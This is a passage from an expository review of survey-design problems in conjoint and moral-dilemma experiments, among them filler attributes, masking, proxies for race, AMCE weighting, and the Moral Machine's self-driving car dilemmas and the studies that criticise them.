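In the first stage, 2,489 people saw a Senate candidate's party, age, and positions on same-sex marriage and health care, then guessed other details. The team accepted a detail as a filler, meaning one that adds work without causing masking, if none of the shown attributes shifted guesses about it by more than seven percentage points. Five of sixteen details passed, including the candidate's elementary school and favourite highway. In the second stage, new respondents chose between candidates described by the same four attributes plus a random number of fillers.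 When five fillers had little effect, the team went up to 35, adding untested details they expected to be just as irrelevant. They repeated the second stage on another online panel.

A second study, on hotel rooms, used fillers that people might care about, such as the pillow material. The table shows how some of the main effects changed.

| What respondents favoured | Effect with no fillers | Effect with many fillers |
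|---|---|---|
| Candidate of own party (first panel) | 0.198 | 0.147 (lowest value, up to 35 fillers) |
| Candidate of own party (second panel) | 0.197 | 0.146 (25 fillers) |
| Candidate sharing own view on same-sex marriage (second panel) | 0.190 | 0.122 (35 fillers) |
| Room with ocean view | 0.175 | 0.082 (18 fillers) |
| Room with free standard internet | 0.303 | 0.131 (18 fillers) |

The effects declined modestly for candidates, although a weak preference against 72-year-olds was no longer detectable with 35 filler attributes. For hotels, six fillers left at least two thirds of each effect, but 18 cut the effects by half or more. The main hotel effects shrank at about the same rate, so their order did not change. Bansak and colleagues conclude that designers should worry more about masking than about the number of attributes, as long as that number stays within the range tested.

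In *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, Fu and Li (2025) gave 1,200 Americans choices between candidates described by two, four, six, eight or ten attributes. The effect of gender was 0.15 when respondents saw only gender and age, 0.10 with four attributes, 0.03 with six, −0.08 with eight and −0.02 with ten. They think people who see only a few attributes give them more weight than they would in real life. If so, the smaller effects in longer surveys may be more realistic.

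Their experiment can't settle this, because it added attributes such as tax policy and religious beliefs, which respondents may already have been guessing from a candidate's gender. Part of the fall could therefore be due to masking, which the first stage of the Senate study was designed to exclude. The hotel data don't settle it either, because in the basic version of Fu and Li's model, a short list inflates the effects of all its attributes by the same factor. Lengthening the list should then shrink them all in proportion, as random answering would.

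Fu and Li also reanalysed the hotel data and found that most attributes changed rank as the list grew, although internet access always came first. Few of their estimates were statistically significant, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The result is compatible with the stable order that Bansak and colleagues found, because that order covered only the four main attributes.

### From senators and hotels to moral choices

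Choosing a senator is a familiar task, and Bansak and colleagues warn that less common choices may be harder. Very few people have had to decide who gets a kidney. Moral surveys may also state risks, and *Exploring how individuals complete the choice tasks in a discrete choice experiment*, an interview study on health surveys, notes that people may not weigh all the attributes, especially when the description includes risk. But the task is easy for a respondent who always saves the greater number, however many attributes are listed.

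*Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* describes growing evidence that people in health surveys often weigh only some of the attributes they are shown. Health economists call this attribute non-attendance and usually treat it as a mental shortcut. In a moral survey, people may instead ignore an attribute on principle, for example because they believe social status must never count, and researchers can't tell the two reasons apart from the choices alone.

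How much fatigue matters also depends on how the results are used. If it shrinks all effects in proportion, it has little effect on a tiebreaker like the one Freedman and colleagues built, which depended mainly on how the profiles ranked. It distorts comparisons between countries more, because respondents in a country where people paid less attention would appear to care less about everything. Bansak and colleagues had a similar problem when the same four attributes explained less of people's choices in the second panel than in the first. They could not tell whether the second panel was less attentive or had different preferences.

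In a short survey, leaving out an attribute is probably a greater risk than overloading respondents by adding one. The kidney study, for example, had only three attributes, and nothing in the evidence on senators or hotels suggests that adding dependents as a fourth would have exhausted respondents.

### Checks a designer can run

The simplest check is to ask people what they assumed. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) asked respondents which attributes were missing from the profiles. A few people named upbringing or life experience, and a couple named things like criminal history. A survey designer can use such answers to choose which attributes to test further.

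A more systematic version is the placebo test, which checks for a difference where there should be none. Each respondent reads about a patient who is either 30 or 70, then guesses something the description left out, and the designer compares the two groups' guesses. Dafoe and colleagues recommend asking about beliefs that the description is likely to change and that could affect the choice, but that aren't about effects of the shown attribute. A difference in guesses about whether the patient has a criminal record would therefore count as a failure, but a difference in guesses about remaining years of life would not, because having fewer years left is a consequence of being 70.

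Asking respondents what they assume about a missing attribute can also create the assumption. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025) argue in *Separate but Unequal* that Americans are reluctant to attack democracies largely because they presume that democracies are white. They cited as evidence the guesses about race that Dafoe and colleagues had collected. Tomz and Weeks (2025) reply in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* that respondents may never have thought about race until someone asked. They re-examined the same survey, in which some people had described the country in their own words before seeing any question about race. None of the hundreds of descriptions mentioned skin colour, and fewer than one respondent in twenty used even a geographic or ethnic term. The criticism is fair, though people may hold an assumption without writing it down. A survey designer can ask the open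 question before the direct one.

Another precaution is to have some respondents guess the missing attribute and others make the choices. In 2025, Aklin and colleagues randomly divided about 4,500 respondents into three groups. One group chose between candidates for mayor with party shown, another chose with party hidden, and the third only guessed each candidate's party. The third group guessed that 70% of Black candidates were Democrats but only 30% of white ones, and 57% of women but 45% of men. These guesses helped Black candidates among Democratic voters and hurt them among Republicans. Averaging over both parties would partly cancel out these effects, so survey designers should also examine masking separately for each group of respondents.

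Randomising whether an attribute appears, as Aklin and colleagues did with party, lets a designer measure directly how much showing it changes the other effects. In the kidney example, showing dependents would lower the age effect from 0.35 to 0.20, and the difference of 0.15 is exactly the part due to guessing. This works only because the two effects add up, so that age counts the same whether or not a patient has dependents. Suppose instead that age counts for 0.10 between patients without dependents and 0.30 between patients with them, and that respondents assume 10% of patients have dependents whatever their age. The age effect is then 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.12, when dependents are hidden, and 0.20 when they are shown for half the patients. The figures differ by 0.08 although nobody has inferred anything from age. Similarly, in the mayor study, showing party changed the effect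 of political experience, but guesses about party explained very little of that effect. A designer therefore also needs the third group to measure how much guessing contributes.

Sometimes a description changes more than the designer intended. Describing one patient as "a single mother of two" and the other as "a patient without children" also changes the information given about sex and marital status, even before respondents make any guesses. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer reviewed articles in two leading political science journals and found that 66% of 29 survey experiments were open to this problem. None of the five conjoint experiments was, presumably because they varied each attribute separately. For designers who need running text, Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many versions of each description so that the result doesn't depend on a single choice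 of words.

### When the missing attribute is a protected trait

When a survey designer leaves out race or religion, respondents may still guess it from something else on the screen, which then serves as a proxy.

Suppose a kidney survey shows each patient's neighbourhood but not their race. Respondents believe that 70% of patients from one neighbourhood and 20% from another belong to an ethnic minority, and the average respondent is 10 percentage points less likely to choose a minority patient. Their assumptions about race would then make them 5 percentage points less likely to choose a patient from the first neighbourhood (0.10 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.05). An algorithm built on these choices would reproduce that bias. Freedman and colleagues prevented inferences from neighbourhood by telling participants that both patients came from the same one. They could not hold drinking constant in the same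 way because they wanted to study its effect, but respondents might associate drinking with a social class.

Survey designers can specify an attribute that respondents would otherwise guess, but this may only partly reduce the differences in what respondents assume. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an experiment in which Americans judged a welfare applicant called either Emily or Latoya, names that suggest a white and a Black woman. The original researcher had included a rating of the applicant's quality as a worker to separate racial hostility from beliefs about work ethic. The rating narrowed the differences in what respondents assumed about the two women's work experience and criminal convictions, but guesses about whether the applicant had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child still differed by name.

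The dispute over democracies shows how hard it can be to establish that one attribute is acting as a proxy for another. If Rathbun and colleagues are right, researchers whose surveys never mentioned race have been reporting a racial preference as a democratic principle. Tomz and Weeks answer that, for this to be true, the word "democracy" must make people think of a white population, and that thought must make them less willing to attack. These are the two conditions for masking, and Tomz and Weeks find neither in the data. They report that respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country than a mostly white one. Kim (2026), in *Racialization of the democratic peace in foundational embedding models*, has since criticised and redone the original study's analysis of word associations. The new results agree with Rathbun and colleagues, so the question is still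 open.

A rule can also disadvantage a group that no respondent was thinking about. If people give lower priority to patients with a certain illness, and that illness is more common in one ethnic group, that group will receive fewer kidneys. The designer can't detect this by asking respondents, and has to apply the rule to real patient records and compare the outcomes for different groups.

One way to remove the influence of guesses about a trait is to show it to some respondents. The designer can estimate the effect of neighbourhood from choices in which race was shown, then build a rule that uses the neighbourhood effect and drops the effect of race. But this means asking people to choose between patients of different races, which Bigman and Gray found objectionable. When race is stated openly, respondents may also hide a bias that they would act on if race were only hinted at.

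A less intrusive method is to show the profiles, without race, to a separate group and ask them to guess each patient's race. Differences in their guesses would not prove that race affected anyone's choices, since the question itself may have prompted them to think about race. But if the guesses don't vary by profile or type of respondent, even when people are asked directly, respondents are unlikely to be treating the remaining attributes as proxies for race.

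## Choosing the scenarios and averaging the choices

Even if a survey listed every relevant attribute and left respondents nothing to guess, the designer would still have to decide which combinations of attributes people see and how often. This affects the results because the AMCE is an average over those combinations. For a survey about sparing the young or the old, it is

AMCE = Σ *w*(*c*) × [P(spared | young, *c*) − P(spared | old, *c*)], summed over all *c*.

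Here *c* is one combination of everything else in the scenario, including the description of the other group, and P is the probability that respondents spare a group with the given description. The bracket is therefore the effect of age on respondents' choices within one combination. The designer sets the weights *w*(*c*), which add up to 1 and determine how much each combination counts.

Suppose respondents favour the young by 0.6 when the young person crosses legally and by only 0.1 when the young person is jaywalking. If the survey shows both situations equally often, the AMCE is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.35. If the designer instead copies a real jaywalking rate of 10%, the AMCE is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.55, even though the respondents' views are the same. The weights matter because age and legality interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the level of the other. If respondents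 favoured the young by 0.6 in both situations, the AMCE would be 0.6 whatever the jaywalking rate.

A car that can detect the signal doesn't need either average, because it could apply the 0.6 or the 0.1 depending on the case. People need an average when they want to describe respondents' views in one number or write a rule about age that ignores the signal.

The weights also depend on which attributes occur together. A survey could include the right shares of jaywalkers and children but still show far too many jaywalking children. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as an average over the "joint distribution" of the other attributes.

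### Equal weights and realistic ones

Most researchers show every level of every attribute equally often. Hainmueller and colleagues suggested this as a default when they introduced the AMCE, although they also wanted researchers to justify their weights. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) reviewed the conjoint experiments that political science journals published between 2014 and 2018. Of the articles reviewed, 88% used equal weights throughout, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text.

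To see how much the choice of weights matters, de la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 1,583 Americans each judged ten pairs of political candidates, described by thirteen attributes. Equal weights had produced some very unusual candidates. Two thirds of the Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with only three of the 296 real Republican legislators. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the original choices, then used it to simulate how respondents would have chosen between candidates who resembled the members of Congress at the time.

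In the original results, being a woman made almost no difference to support for a candidate for Congress (−0.09 percentage points). With realistic Republican profiles, it lowered support by 1.98 points, and with realistic Democratic profiles, it raised support by 5.69. The original average had hidden these opposite effects. For presidential candidates, the original effect of −2.42 points barely changed with realistic profiles, because the effect of gender hardly depended on the candidate's other attributes.

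The researchers could not have corrected the congressional result just by separating the parties. Party accounted for less than a fifth of the change for Democrats, and the rest came from small contributions by many attributes, such as the candidate's position on military spending. These figures rely on a model that includes interactions between two attributes but not among three or more. De la Cuesta and colleagues got similar results when they added the most likely three-way interactions.

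Their second reanalysis looks at an experiment that always showed a candidate's party and varied how many other details appeared. Belonging to the respondent's own party raises a candidate's chances by 61.84 points if each of the other details appears 20% of the time, but by only 38.39 points if each appears 80% of the time. Most of the drop came from showing the candidate's positions on abortion and spending, which suggests respondents had been using party mainly as a cue for those positions.

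De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend that researchers choose a target population of profiles as deliberately as they choose a population of respondents, and draw the survey's profiles from it. If researchers know how common each level of an attribute is but not how the levels of different attributes combine, they can draw each attribute's levels separately at their real rates, provided that three-way interactions are negligible. They can also use a model to reweight a finished survey, though the estimates will be less precise. Where no natural target exists, they should try several plausible distributions and see whether the conclusions hold.

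The last piece of advice is the most useful for moral surveys, because there is no list of fatal dilemmas to copy. Awad and colleagues note that even the frequency of such dilemmas is extremely hard to estimate, since a driver who dies cannot report having faced one. Realistic weights aren't morally neutral either. If wheelchair users are involved in few accidents, people's views about those accidents will barely affect the average in a survey that copies real accident rates. That is appropriate for predicting how the public will react to a typical year of crashes, but less so for judging a rule, because a rare case may be the one that reveals what is wrong with it.

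### How the Moral Machine drew its dilemmas

Each session on the Moral Machine contained two dilemmas about each of six dimensions (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status) and one that was entirely random. In the other twelve, the site also randomised whether the car had to swerve to spare a given group, whether one group was in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues calculate that this allowed 25,594,686 different dilemmas, not counting the random ones.

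About 82% of those dilemmas are about the number of characters, because there are many ways to add characters to a group. Age, gender and fitness together account for roughly one in 800. If the team had drawn evenly from the full list, visitors would have answered questions about little except numbers and pets. The team instead gave each dimension two dilemmas per session. That was sensible, but "equal weights" can also mean giving equal weight to every dilemma or to every level of an attribute.

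The team showed dilemmas without a traffic signal more often than dilemmas with one. When they estimated the effects of attributes other than legality, they reweighted the answers so that legal crossings, illegal crossings and crossings with no signal counted equally. Their reason was that the original shares did not reflect reality, but equal shares don't either. A further analysis avoided this problem by reporting the effects separately for each type of crossing.

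The team also had to decide which groups could face each other. In an ordinary conjoint experiment, the computer draws the two profiles independently, so two elderly people may face each other. In the dilemmas behind the Moral Machine's main results, the young always faced the old, women always faced men, and humans always faced pets. Awad and colleagues estimate that if half of the dilemmas had paired groups of the same kind, the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status would have been half as large. When two elderly groups face each other, exactly one survives, so the elderly are spared half the time. The young are also spared half the time when two young groups face each other, so the gap between young and old in these dilemmas is zero. Averaging it with the published gap of 0.49 gives about 0.25.

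The team expects the same change to leave the effect of number at 0.51 and raise the effect of legality above 0.35, because people would rely more on the signal when the victims were alike. The effect of species would fall from 0.58 to 0.29. Sparing the lawful would then rank above sparing humans and sparing the young. Awad and colleagues propose the three strongest preferences as building blocks for machine ethics, and sparing the young would no longer be one of them.

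They consider that comparison unfair, and they have a point. The published effects of number and legality also come from pairs that differ on the attribute in question, so diluting only the other five would be inconsistent. But as the team says, the published ranking holds only for accidents in which the two groups differ on the attribute. It does not show how much age would matter across all the accidents a car might have.

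### What the scenarios rule out

In the dilemmas, the car's brakes have suddenly failed, it is certain who is in each group and who will die, and the respondent has no personal tie to any of them. These simplifications exclude some considerations that many people regard as morally important.

One thing the scenarios leave out is risk. Respondents can't say how a car should divide danger among people, or what it should do when it is unsure what it has detected. Someone who would want a car to swerve to spare a child, even if that killed an adult, might not want it to do the same for a shape that has a 60% chance of being a child.

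The Moral Machine showed visitors only some of the facts about responsibility that may bear on who should be exposed to danger. They could see who was jaywalking and who was riding in the car, but not why the brakes had failed. A person might think that an owner who had ignored a warning light for weeks should die rather than a pedestrian, but that an owner whose new car had a factory defect should not. The scenarios did not distinguish between these two owners.

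The scenarios left out relationships altogether. Many parents believe they owe their own children protection they don't owe strangers, and a family car often carries the buyer's children. Respondents had no way to say whether a car should take such duties into account or ignore them.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that even their sample could not capture the full complexity of these dilemmas. Their argument that certain outcomes kept the project tractable is weaker than it seems. Allowing five levels of risk of death for each group would have multiplied the number of possible dilemmas by 25, to about 640 million, but a conjoint experiment estimates average effects and doesn't need an answer to every dilemma. The Moral Machine's estimates were also already far more precise than anyone needed. The greater difficulty would have been getting visitors to weigh probabilities in a quick game played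 with pictures. The team had earlier found that personal ties had little effect on people's preferences, which is a good reason to expect similar results without them, but not a reason to think that such ties don't matter morally.

### One crash or a policy for every crash

A visitor to the Moral Machine judges one crash at a time, but a car's software applies the same rule to every crash. In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues that the project therefore asks the wrong question, and that designers should instead ask what kind of world a rule would create. "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy," she writes. A decision that seems acceptable in a single case can be unjust as a general rule, because many such decisions may together disadvantage one group.

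Her main example is a supermarket car park where every car spares children at the expense of the elderly. Children could run about safely, but old people would risk their lives by going shopping and would in effect lose access to a public place. She raises similar problems for other rules. If cars always avoided people in the road, even by swerving onto the pavement, everyone would have a reason to walk in the road. If cars avoided only those who were crossing legally, people could be killed for jaywalking.

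Thinking about policies also brings up options that the Moral Machine's two pictures did not offer visitors. A city can put up guardrails, move its crossings and improve sightlines so that the choice arises less often. For the cases that remain, Jaques suggests that the right rule might involve chance, since it seems unfair to decide in advance who will be harmed.

She also thinks the format encourages prejudice. When people have to choose and know only the victims' build or occupation, they will base their choice on that. The site's categories are also poor guides to anyone's value to society. A "criminal" could be a mass murderer or someone convicted of using marijuana.

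A defender of the Moral Machine could reply that visitors were choosing what the self-driving car should do, not what they would do behind the wheel, so some may have had a general rule in mind. A better reply is that the car park example depends on how often the rule applies. Old people would stay away only if cars there regularly had to choose between them and children. In the Moral Machine, the choice arises only when the brakes have failed and somebody is certain to die. If that is extremely rare, a rule about it won't change where anyone shops or walks. Awad and colleagues add that society needs to agree beforehand on how cars should handle such cases, however rare. Better crossings would make these cases rarer, but some would remain, as Jaques accepts.

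This reply answers her predictions about behaviour, but not her objection that such rules violate people's moral equality. A rule that ranks the old below the young can be insulting even if no car ever applies it. Also, someone who defends the Moral Machine by stressing how rare its dilemmas are can't then use its results to settle everyday driving decisions. Awad and colleagues say that cars will more commonly have to divide up risks of harm that is possible but not inevitable, such as when deciding how much room to leave a cyclist as a lorry approaches. Cars make such decisions on every journey, so the effects could add up in the way Jaques describes.

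A survey could meet part of her objection by using policies as the profiles. Respondents would choose between two rules, each described by how many children, adults and elderly people it would be expected to kill in a year and how it would affect people's freedom to walk about. They would be judging the rules directly, though they would still depend on the designer to include the consequences that matter.

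### When the average contradicts the majority

The AMCE averages over respondents as well as scenarios, and the result can be the opposite of what most respondents prefer. Suppose five people judge accidents in which either a woman or a man will die. Three of them favour women, but sex decides only 20% of their comparisons. In the rest they go by other attributes, which favour each sex equally often. The other two people spare the man every time. Being a woman therefore has an effect of 0.2 for three respondents and −1 for two, and the average is

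(3 × 0.2 − 2 × 1) / 5 = −0.28.

The survey would report a preference for sparing men, although three of the five respondents prefer to spare women.

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that this can happen even when every respondent is rational. *Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020), a conference talk on the dispute, reproduces the paper's example of an election with five voters and four possible candidates, a man and a woman from each party. Three voters care most about party and prefer Republicans. Within a party, they prefer men. The other two care most about gender and prefer women. Among candidates of the same gender, they prefer Democrats. So when a man and a woman from the same party compete, the man wins three votes to two.

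If each candidate runs against each of the other three, each competes for 15 votes. The Republican man receives 9 votes and the Republican woman 10. The Democratic man receives 5 and the Democratic woman 6. In both parties the woman receives one more vote than the man, so the AMCE favours women, although most voters prefer men. This happens because the two voters who prefer women put gender first, while the three who prefer men choose by gender only when the candidates share a party.

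In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022) agree that a positive AMCE does not show that a majority prefers the attribute. They defend the AMCE because it equals the attribute's average effect on a candidate's expected vote share, as long as the survey's respondents and profiles resemble the voters and candidates in the election. In the example, the women do receive more votes. Real candidates nearly always differ in several ways, so a voter who cares intensely about an attribute will act on it more often than one who cares slightly.

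Bansak and colleagues illustrate this with handedness. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal. A count of how many people preferred each attribute could make handedness look more important than a candidate's policies. The AMCE of handedness would be close to zero, which is a better guide to how people vote. They also compare the AMCE to the average effect of a medicine, which can be good because the drug saves a few lives, even if most patients get nothing from it but mild side effects.

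According to Imai, the two sides agree on what the AMCE measures and disagree only about whether it is the useful quantity for studying elections. Applied researchers have started to warn in their own work that AMCEs can differ in sign from the preference of the majority. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), for example, includes this warning with the AMCEs it reports.

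The defence is convincing for elections but doesn't carry over easily to moral questions. "Intensity" here means how often an attribute decides a person's choices, not how strongly they feel or how good their reasons are. In the invented example, a respondent who always spares men has five times as much influence on the result as one who favours women only in close cases. Averaging therefore gives the most influence to people who follow a single rule without exception. Someone who weighs several considerations has less influence on the result for each one, but may hold their view just as firmly.

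This kind of intensity also depends on the other attributes in the survey. *Lexicographic Preferences in Candidate Choice* reports that a candidate's gender has a larger effect when both candidates belong to the same party, because party no longer decides the choice. The Moral Machine deliberately created similar ties. In its gender dilemmas, both groups were the same size and each woman had a male counterpart, such as a female athlete and a male athlete. Its gender effect of 0.12 therefore comes from accidents in which the characters differed only in gender. The effect would probably have been smaller if the groups had also differed in size, because many visitors would have saved the larger group regardless of gender.

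### Matching the figure to the question

An AMCE with realistic weights is suited to predicting choices between options that differ in many ways. For example, a transport ministry comparing packages of rules for self-driving cars might want to know how much public support a package would lose if it gave priority to the young. The ministry could ask respondents to choose between whole packages, and the AMCE would be the average change in support. People with firm views should count for more in that forecast, because they are more likely to accept or reject a package over this one rule.

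The claim that most people think cars should spare women is different, because it is about how many people hold a view. Bansak and colleagues find that researchers can't reliably estimate that number from ordinary conjoint data, since each respondent makes too few relevant choices to show which view they hold. A Moral Machine session, for example, had only two dilemmas devoted to gender. Bansak and colleagues suggest that a direct question may work better. It would also let respondents say that sex should make no difference.

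If a government plans to put two rules to a vote, it needs to know which would win. A change in average support doesn't show this, because a rule that gains ten points may still lose. Estimating the chance of winning is harder than estimating an AMCE. Bansak and colleagues give the example of candidates with eight two-level attributes, for whom there are 16,383 possible contests between a woman and a man. A thousand respondents who each made 20 choices would provide little more than one answer per contest, so researchers have to use a statistical model to estimate the results, which simulations suggest can work.

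An engineer who wants a machine to follow public preferences case by case needs the separate effects, such as the 0.6 for lawful pedestrians and the 0.1 for jaywalkers. Whether the machine ought to follow those preferences is another moral question. Anyone who worries that a rule may wrong a minority needs to know how many people object to it and why, because an average that looks like mild approval can hide strong objections from a few people.

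## Choosing the permitted answers and the wording

A Moral Machine visitor who thought a car should ignore the victims' gender still had to choose one of two pictures, and the team counted that choice like any other. Bigman and Gray suspected that the forced choice made people seem more in favor of unequal treatment than they were, and ran three studies to test this.

### Adding a third answer

The researchers first asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how engineers should program self-driving cars. There were eight questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's attributes except species. About half the participants, chosen at random, had to say which group a car should kill and which it should save. The rest could also pick a third answer, such as "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

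When participants could only choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7% saved women, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. The results for age, which Paulo and colleagues take from the study's supplement, showed a smaller but still large change. When forced to choose, 96.1% saved children, but when equal treatment was an option, 77.3% chose it and only 22.2% saved children.

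Because people were randomly assigned to see the third answer or not, about 98% of the forced group would presumably also have chosen equality on gender if they had been offered it. If those people had picked by coin toss, about half the group would have saved women. Nearly nine in ten did, so most people who thought gender shouldn't count must have broken the tie in favor of women. A forced choice can therefore produce a large majority for a rule that almost nobody wants.

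The Moral Machine team concede in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) that visitors could not say outright that an attribute should not count, but argue that anyone who wanted cars to ignore age could have decided on some other basis.

This defence is fairly convincing for gender. The Moral Machine's gender effect of 0.12 means that visitors spared the women about 56% of the time, far less often than people who had only gender to go by. The defence is less convincing for age, because visitors spared the young about three times in four. Either most of them wanted age to count, or many who would have chosen equality used age when equality wasn't an option.

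Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One decided only by features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether it had to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car got 89.9% of the votes. The question is about a policy, as Jaques recommends, but it bundles the personal features together. Neither car suited someone who wanted cars to spare children but not to favour the rich. There may be many such people, since 38.8% of the participants in another of Bigman and Gray's studies wanted cars to save the young.

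### The missing word "kill"

Awad and colleagues also object to the wording. Two of the answers said that the car would kill someone, while the equality answer did not mention killing. The same policy sounds much worse if one says that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray had anticipated the problem and asked another 843 Americans the same questions with a different third answer, that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this answer for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The clearest change was on obeying the law, where 53.1% now preferred to spare law-abiding people.

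Awad and colleagues point out that support for the equality answer fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On age, it fell from 77.3% to 61.1%. That is a large change for a few words, but the wording may not explain all of it because the samples also differed. The original participants came from two countries and roughly matched their populations, while the reworded questions went to an American online panel. Bigman and Gray could have separated the effects of wording and sample by randomly giving each wording to half of the same sample.

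The wording matters much more for some conclusions than for others. On gender, support for equality fell by only about five points, so the missing word cannot explain why almost nobody wanted cars to favour women. On age, a different sample or a harsher description might have removed the majority for equality.

### The sliders and where they started

After judging the dilemmas, Moral Machine users could state their views directly on a page that also let them choose equal treatment. The page had a slider for each of the nine attributes. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users moved it to show whom cars should favour and how strongly. The midpoint meant equal treatment and had no description that might make it sound kind or cruel.

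Awad and colleagues analysed the slider positions set by 585,531 users. For species, number, age and legality, the most common position was away from the midpoint, which fits the strong preferences in the main results. The most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, where the main results had shown only weak preferences. The one clear mismatch was the preference for high status, which appeared in the main results but not on the sliders.

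However, each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's own preference, based on the choices they had just made, rather than at the midpoint. Someone who had repeatedly spared the young would have found the age slider already close to the baby, and may have left it there or moved it too little. Paulo and colleagues add that people might not want to contradict their earlier decisions. The sliders could therefore have matched users' choices in the dilemmas more closely than their considered views did.

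This could also have affected the weak preferences. A user whose choices showed no pattern on gender would have found that slider near the midpoint, and leaving it there would have looked like a preference for treating men and women equally. The agreement on eight attributes is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and weaker than the mismatch on status, which users could produce only by moving the slider.

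Awad and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis for each slider with only the users who had moved it, and found much the same pattern. But for at least one attribute, this left only 190,862 people, about a third of the total. Users who moved a slider may also still have stopped too close to where it began. Starting each slider at a random position would have shown how much the starting point mattered.

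### What "equally" leaves open

If a car must hit either a man or a woman, treating them equally doesn't determine which way it should steer. This remains true if the car ignores personal features or fails to detect them, which Bigman and Gray suggested as ways to value lives equally. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) therefore proposes replacing "equality" with "impartiality", a term taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert, for whom a choice is impartial when certain considerations don't influence it. Impartiality only excludes reasons, so the car needs a further rule to determine what it should do.

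Many rules are impartial in this sense. A car could always stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between staying on course and swerving. These rules can give people different chances of survival. If a woman is standing in the car's path and a man is standing to one side, staying on course always kills the woman, while choosing at random gives each the same chance of survival. Someone who thinks equality means equal chances would reject the first rule, even though it doesn't depend on gender.

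Sometimes one rule is not enough. In another of their examples, a car will kill a child and its mother if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Staying on course would be impartial but would needlessly kill them both. A random choice among all three options would still kill both a third of the time. The car would have to rule out staying on course, to save as many lives as possible, and then choose at random between swerving left and right.

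The ambiguity is even greater when the groups differ in size. In Bigman and Gray's original study, participants were asked whether a car should save more people or fewer, and 39.7% of those offered equality as a third answer chose it. Some may have meant that the car should toss a coin, and others that every person counts the same, which is a common reason for saving the larger group. When the third answer mentioned killing, only 17.9% chose it.

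Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman surveyed 102 people to find out which rules people accept. Each person judged three dilemmas, between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. They saw each dilemma three times, and each time one of the three answers was a different impartial rule: inaction, random choice or alternation. Participants chose the impartial answer 68.08% of the time. They chose inaction most often, in 76.14% of the cases where it was offered, followed by random choice at 66.99% and alternation at 61.11%.

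If people had cared only about impartiality, all three rules would have been equally popular. The 15-point gap between inaction and alternation shows that some people also cared which rule was used. The preference for inaction is therefore hard to interpret, because a person may choose it because they believe cars should never swerve into someone, whatever they think about gender or age. The best evidence that people wanted impartiality comes from those who chose the impartial answer under all three rules.

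The type of dilemma made a bigger difference than the rule. Participants chose the impartial answer in 89.54% of gender dilemmas and 73.53% of status dilemmas, but only 41.17% of age dilemmas. The table compares these figures with those of Bigman and Gray.

| Third answer offered | Chosen on gender | Chosen on age | Chosen on number of lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% | 39.7% |
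| Decide whom to kill without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% | 17.9% |
| Inaction, random choice or alternation (averaged) | 89.5% | 41.2% | not asked |

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman think the difference in wording may explain why they found less support for equality in the age column, but they warn that the studies are hard to compare. To support equality, their participants had to accept a particular rule, inaction, whereas Bigman and Gray's could agree to equal treatment and imagine whichever rule they liked. Someone who wanted a random choice had to reject inaction or settle for it. Their sample was also much smaller, and each participant saw nine similar questions in a row. These differences make it hard to conclude that support for equality disappears once people see what it involves. The three studies agree that far more people want cars to ignore gender than age, but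 they don't show whether a majority wants cars to ignore age.

### Leaving it to chance

Random choice gives both potential victims the same chance of being spared, so several researchers have offered it as the third answer. In *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021), De Freitas and Cikara found that people were more outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group than by cars that killed at random. This was true even when respondents did not favour the group. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman suspect that people accepted chance because it was the only impartial option available, not because they found it attractive in itself.

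*Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) tested whether people would choose at random when this risked two people losing money instead of one. Students at a German university earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. Some of them then had to decide whether one person or two others would lose their earnings, or let a computer choose with equal probability. With real money at stake, 46% chose the random draw and 48% took the money from the one person. When the decision was hypothetical, 34.6% chose the draw. Only about 50 people made the decision in each version, so the difference between the versions could easily be due to chance.

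When 72 other students rated how moral each decision was, half gave the most points to the person who had used the random draw. This suggests that many people see a random choice as the right thing to do. Some of the students who used the draw may still have been avoiding responsibility for the decision, but they could not have used it to stay ignorant of the result, because they knew they would find out who had lost their money.

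Bodenschatz and colleagues then asked Americans about a self-driving car that would kill either one pedestrian or two. Choosing at random would mean an even chance of killing two, but 30.6% still wanted the car to do so. Support for a random choice was low but far from zero, although Paulo and colleagues later suggested that support for equality might collapse if people realised it meant choosing at random and so sometimes killing more people.

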